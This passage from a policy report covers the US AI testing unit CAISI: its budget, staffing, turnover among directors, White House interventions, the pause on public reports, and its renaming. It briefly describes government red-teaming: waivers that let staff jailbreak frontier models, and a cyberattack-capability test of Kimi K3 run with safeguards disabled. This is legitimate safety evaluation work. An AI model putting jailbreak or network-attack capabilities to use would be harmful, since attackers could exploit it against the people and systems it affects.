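The Partnerships team makes much of the other teams' work possible. According to the March slides, CAISI's agreements with frontier developers waive the companies' terms of service, which would otherwise forbid CAISI staff from jailbreaking the models. Separate agreements with research organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio give CAISI access to private benchmarks and data. Through METR, CAISI still draws on Christiano's earlier work.

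### Who leads the teams

Bergman is the only team head clearly identified in an attributed report. The careers page names none. IFP's *Jason Liang* describes Liang as a member of technical staff who works with developers and other agencies to evaluate models for national security risks, but does not say he leads a team. Jesse Dunietz, who spoke at the same event as Bergman, leads work on AI standards, policy and international engagement at NIST, but GovCIO does not place him in CAISI.

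The March slides list Andrew Kane as CAISI's chief of staff but do not describe his duties. His job was probably similar to that of Mara Quintero Campbell, who held the same title in 2024. He presented on technical work, but that is not evidence that he decided how to test models.

The missing names may partly reflect how CAISI organises its work. It advertised on the federal jobs site USAJOBS for a member of technical staff in Frontier Assessment who might work alone or lead a team, set technical direction and coordinate projects. The senior grade required a year of specialised experience that included leading technical teams and projects. CAISI therefore expected some members of technical staff to lead, so a list of formal heads would not show everyone who shaped the tests.

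*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, mentioned departures from the centre. Without a public list of leads for 2025 and 2026, outsiders can't tell how many of those who left had directed technical work. Christiano's move is the only well-documented case, and he did not leave completely.

### Hiring and money

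In late 2025 CAISI was trying to grow. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reported that on 19 December NIST had invited AI experts to take part through federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with non-profits. For the Frontier Assessment notice, NIST used a special authority that let it hire directly and skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants, because it had a "severe shortage of candidates" for such work.

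The job had drawbacks for researchers who could work at a frontier developer instead. New employees had to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and every year thereafter. They could also face a one-year trial period, after which they would lose their jobs unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest. Appointments could be extended for up to four years.

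By 30 September 2026 none of the six teams was hiring. The careers page gives no reason. The teams might have filled their vacancies, run out of money or been waiting for a permanent director. Researchers could still apply to Applied Systems through a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. Even so, a halt in hiring across all six teams is a poor sign for a unit with seventeen taskings, recent departures and a growing number of developers to work with.

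CAISI is plausibly short of money. According to ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the UK institute gets, although the UK has far fewer leading AI companies. CAISI can borrow expertise from other agencies, and developers give it access to their models, so its budget is an imperfect measure of its capacity. But borrowed experts have other duties, and CAISI still needs its own staff to design tests and interpret the results.

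The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million and its staff to 184, or about $457,000 per employee, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would support about 22 people, close to the AI Safety Institute's apparent size in the summer of 2024. This rough comparison suggests that the centre's funding suits a unit of its original size better than one with its current duties.

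Groups with different interests support the idea. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, recommended $50 million to $100 million a year. OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though a company may have its own reasons to prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator. IFP is not completely detached either, since it lists Liang as one of its technology fellows.

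IFP called its figure a minimum, because preparing for AI systems that can automate AI research would probably take far more. It wanted CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, where they could follow major research projects and see how the companies used their unreleased models. It considered the centre's autonomy more important than its size, and recommended a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

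## The director's post and White House control

No permanent director of the unit has lasted longer than about three months since Elizabeth Kelly resigned in February 2025. For more than a year, nobody publicly held the job. In 2026, the White House reportedly forced out one director and told the unit to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

### Fourteen months without a named director

No successor to Kelly is known to have been announced before April 2026. NIST had no permanent director either. Five days after Kelly left, Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt was NIST's acting director, that Trump had not nominated anyone for the job, and that Burkhardt could stay until roughly August.

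Burkhardt was a lawyer by background. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, he was the department's chief counsel for technology from 2003 to 2006, when he supervised legal work for NIST projects such as the investigation of the World Trade Center disaster. He returned in January 2025 as NIST's deputy director and was to act as director until a permanent one took office. The permanent director took office on 30 June 2026, but it is unclear whether Burkhardt remained acting director until then.

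As acting head of NIST, Burkhardt was above the institute in the chain of command, but he does not seem to have become its acting director. NIST's June 2025 slides listed acting heads for several offices but none for CAISI. Its March 2026 slides listed only one CAISI official, Andrew Kane, the chief of staff. The director's post was probably vacant, with Kane and the senior technical staff running the unit day to day.

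The unit kept working without a director, but it had no leader of its own to speak for it in public, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, 23 April. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of the report, attributes the account to people who spoke anonymously about private conversations. They said officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, and one added that some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice in advance.

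The Commerce Department's account does not mention the White House. The department told Mitchell (2026), for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had selected Chris Fall to lead CAISI. Mitchell reported that the department chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

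Both accounts of the timing can be true, since a new employee can still be onboarding on the fourth day. They differ on who made the decision, and only the Post's sources give a reason for it. Their explanation is plausible. Anthropic had told the Pentagon not to use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company and the administration were fighting in court. Departments also rarely hire a director and reverse the decision within a week, and Commerce has not offered another explanation.

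Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought it obvious that Burns had lost the job over Anthropic, and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal." Ball was inferring the motive, but he had less reason than most critics to think badly of the administration. He also said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the post.

Conflicts of interest were a reasonable concern because CAISI tests Anthropic's models. Giving up the stock dealt with the financial conflict. Burns could also have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic, though a director who can't take part in decisions about a leading developer is less useful. But the Post's sources linked the objection to the company's feud with the administration, and Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model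 at the time.

### Fall's resignation and Raman's double role

Fall took over in late April. He spoke for CAISI when it announced its new testing agreements on 5 May, calling independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI" (Axios: *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

In June Fall had to deal with a dispute over Anthropic's newest models. Lutnick imposed export controls on them because of their offensive cyber capabilities, which led to the takedown of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. The article, a guide to who was running AI policy, profiled Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two White House officials, and mentioned Fall in one sentence.

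Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong." NIST's list of CAISI's publications contains no report on those tests, so the public heard the government's finding from Anthropic.

Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. The department gave no details of the circumstances, Johnson noted in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary." The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman presented Fall as "the next Director." But the official also said that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only twenty days earlier, so the search must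 have begun almost as soon as he arrived, which gives the department's explanation some support.

Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, and Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The unit still had no permanent leader on 8 November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

### What Burns, Fall and Raman brought to the job

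| Person | Time in charge | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026, by the Post's account | Researcher at OpenAI; member of technical staff at Anthropic from December 2024 |
| Chris Fall | Late April to July 2026 | Acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research; director of the Energy Department's Office of Science; vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation |
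| Arvind Raman | Acting director since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University; director of NIST since June 2026 |

Burns was the only one of the three who had worked at companies that CAISI tests. He could have judged the quality of an evaluation himself, and might have been both director and technical leader. He had no known experience running a government body.

Fall, by contrast, had managed large scientific programmes and worked on defence and national security in the White House science office, which prepared him well to deal with the agencies that help CAISI test for weapons and cyber risks. But he had no known record of research on frontier models and would have had to rely on his staff for that expertise.

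Raman knows engineering research and controls NIST's other resources, so he can lend CAISI people from elsewhere in the agency, but he is short of time. He had been running NIST, which has thousands of employees, for less than a month when he also took on CAISI, shortly before Christiano cut back to one day a week.

### The June order and the halt to publication

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release, so that officials can prepare critical infrastructure for new cyber risks. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. Developers can refuse, as they could under CAISI's own agreements.

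Budd wrote that the three agencies the order put in charge of classified cyber testing, including the Treasury and the NSA, would also decide when a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model." Although CAISI had been the government's main testing unit, the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments, including some of the most important test results, with developers and researchers.

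A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, identified one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who works in the White House. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Fall was its director at the time, but nothing in Gizmodo's summary suggests that the decision was his.

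The reported reason was a growing fear that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a serious argument for keeping some results secret, since a detailed report on what a model can do and which safeguards fail could help an attacker choose a tool. It is a weaker argument for withholding everything, because CAISI could publish a short summary or wait until the developer had fixed the problem.

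The pause also came during a struggle over who should do the testing. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. CAISI could therefore lose authority even if no one had concluded that its tests were poor.

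### What CAISI still published

CAISI released its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Its general capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

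On 23 July, three days after Commerce confirmed Fall's departure, CAISI and the UK institute published the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The testers told the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

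The comparison gave the public some information about American models during the supposed halt. The testers had turned off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the strongest models could run any code they chose on about 20, while Kimi K3 could do so on none.

CAISI also published guidance after June, including practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do. But the model assessments on NIST's list since June are all of Chinese systems, and the last pre-deployment test listed dates from before the unit became CAISI. The pause seems to have mainly affected reports on American models. CAISI had already published few of those, so the instruction may have changed less than the headlines implied, but it meant CAISI could no longer publish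 more as the models grew more dangerous.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected. In the June letter, Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

A U.S. Senate letter (2026) on access to AI models followed on 3 August, addressed to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Raman, who by then was running both NIST and CAISI, was not among them, so the senators evidently expected answers from more senior officials.

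Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) called the delay in finding a permanent director "dangerous" given how fast American and Chinese AI was developing. He was also worried that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), which was a narrower complaint than the reports of a complete halt to publication.

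The published summaries support Khanna. CAISI's summary of the GLM-5.2 results covers capabilities, hijacking, jailbreaks and biological questions, but not party narratives, which were prominent in the 2025 DeepSeek report. The Kimi K3 test covered only cyber capabilities. However, the Action Plan called for CAISI to publish such evaluations "as appropriate," so leaving them out did not clearly break its instructions. Fear of cyberattacks does not easily explain the omission, because a count of propaganda in a model's answers would not help an attacker.

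### The name CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force

The unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the end of September 2026. The exact date is uncertain, but NIST last edited its general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump hosted a White House meeting on AI.

The White House uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people. The new name therefore does not limit the unit to future systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same six functions that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and names no director.

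A potentially larger change came in early October, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) linked it to his meeting the week before with the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with three other officials. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and neither does CAISI.

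The Force is supposed to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Clayton may also allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could take over some of CAISSI's work on voluntary standards, but it could also give CAISSI more to do if the companies' standards needed an outside tester. It is unclear how the Force and CAISSI are supposed to work together.

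### An informal line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The report, as carried by ABC News, did not name the office.

Officially, the unit answers to NIST's director. When Fall resigned, Commerce said that Raman would "continue to oversee" it, and no announcement has changed that. The official and reported arrangements could coexist, with Raman signing off on the work while staff also briefed the White House. Federal agencies regularly talk to the White House, so briefings alone would not show that it controls the unit. The available accounts do not establish whether the White House only receives information or can also tell staff what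 to test and what to leave out.

There is too little evidence to identify the office. It could be Clayton's group, the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House mentioned in its statement to the Associated Press. However, the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, and Clayton himself heads the intelligence agencies, a post outside the White House. It could also be Cairncross's office, given his reported part in the publication pause, or the White House science office, which is listed as a partner in CAISSI's mandate.

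### Independence, influence and money

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do such work. No officials are publicly known to have altered a test result. But in 2026 the White House reportedly intervened in who gets the director's job and what stays unpublished, which gives more reason to worry about those decisions than about altered results.

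Others argued that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It lacked influence when it was further from him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the American system for vetting models had little effect on outcomes and that the administration had been able to sideline CAISI. The unit may do more good if its results reach the president's advisers before they decide on export controls than if it writes careful reports that nobody in power reads.

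The promise of money is less convincing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Yet its allocation in November was still $10 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thought it needed close to $100 million a year. Congress would have to approve spending on that scale, and members of both parties have objected to the secrecy White House control has brought.

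Informal access also depends on who holds office. By June 2026 David Sacks, one of the main architects of Trump's AI policy, had stepped back, and Sriram Krishnan, another, was preparing to leave, as was Cairncross's head of policy. A unit that relied on any of them for protection would have had to find someone else to provide it. Obernolte's bill would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. That would protect it more securely than a friendly official can, though Congress would still have to specify who decides what CAISI publishes.
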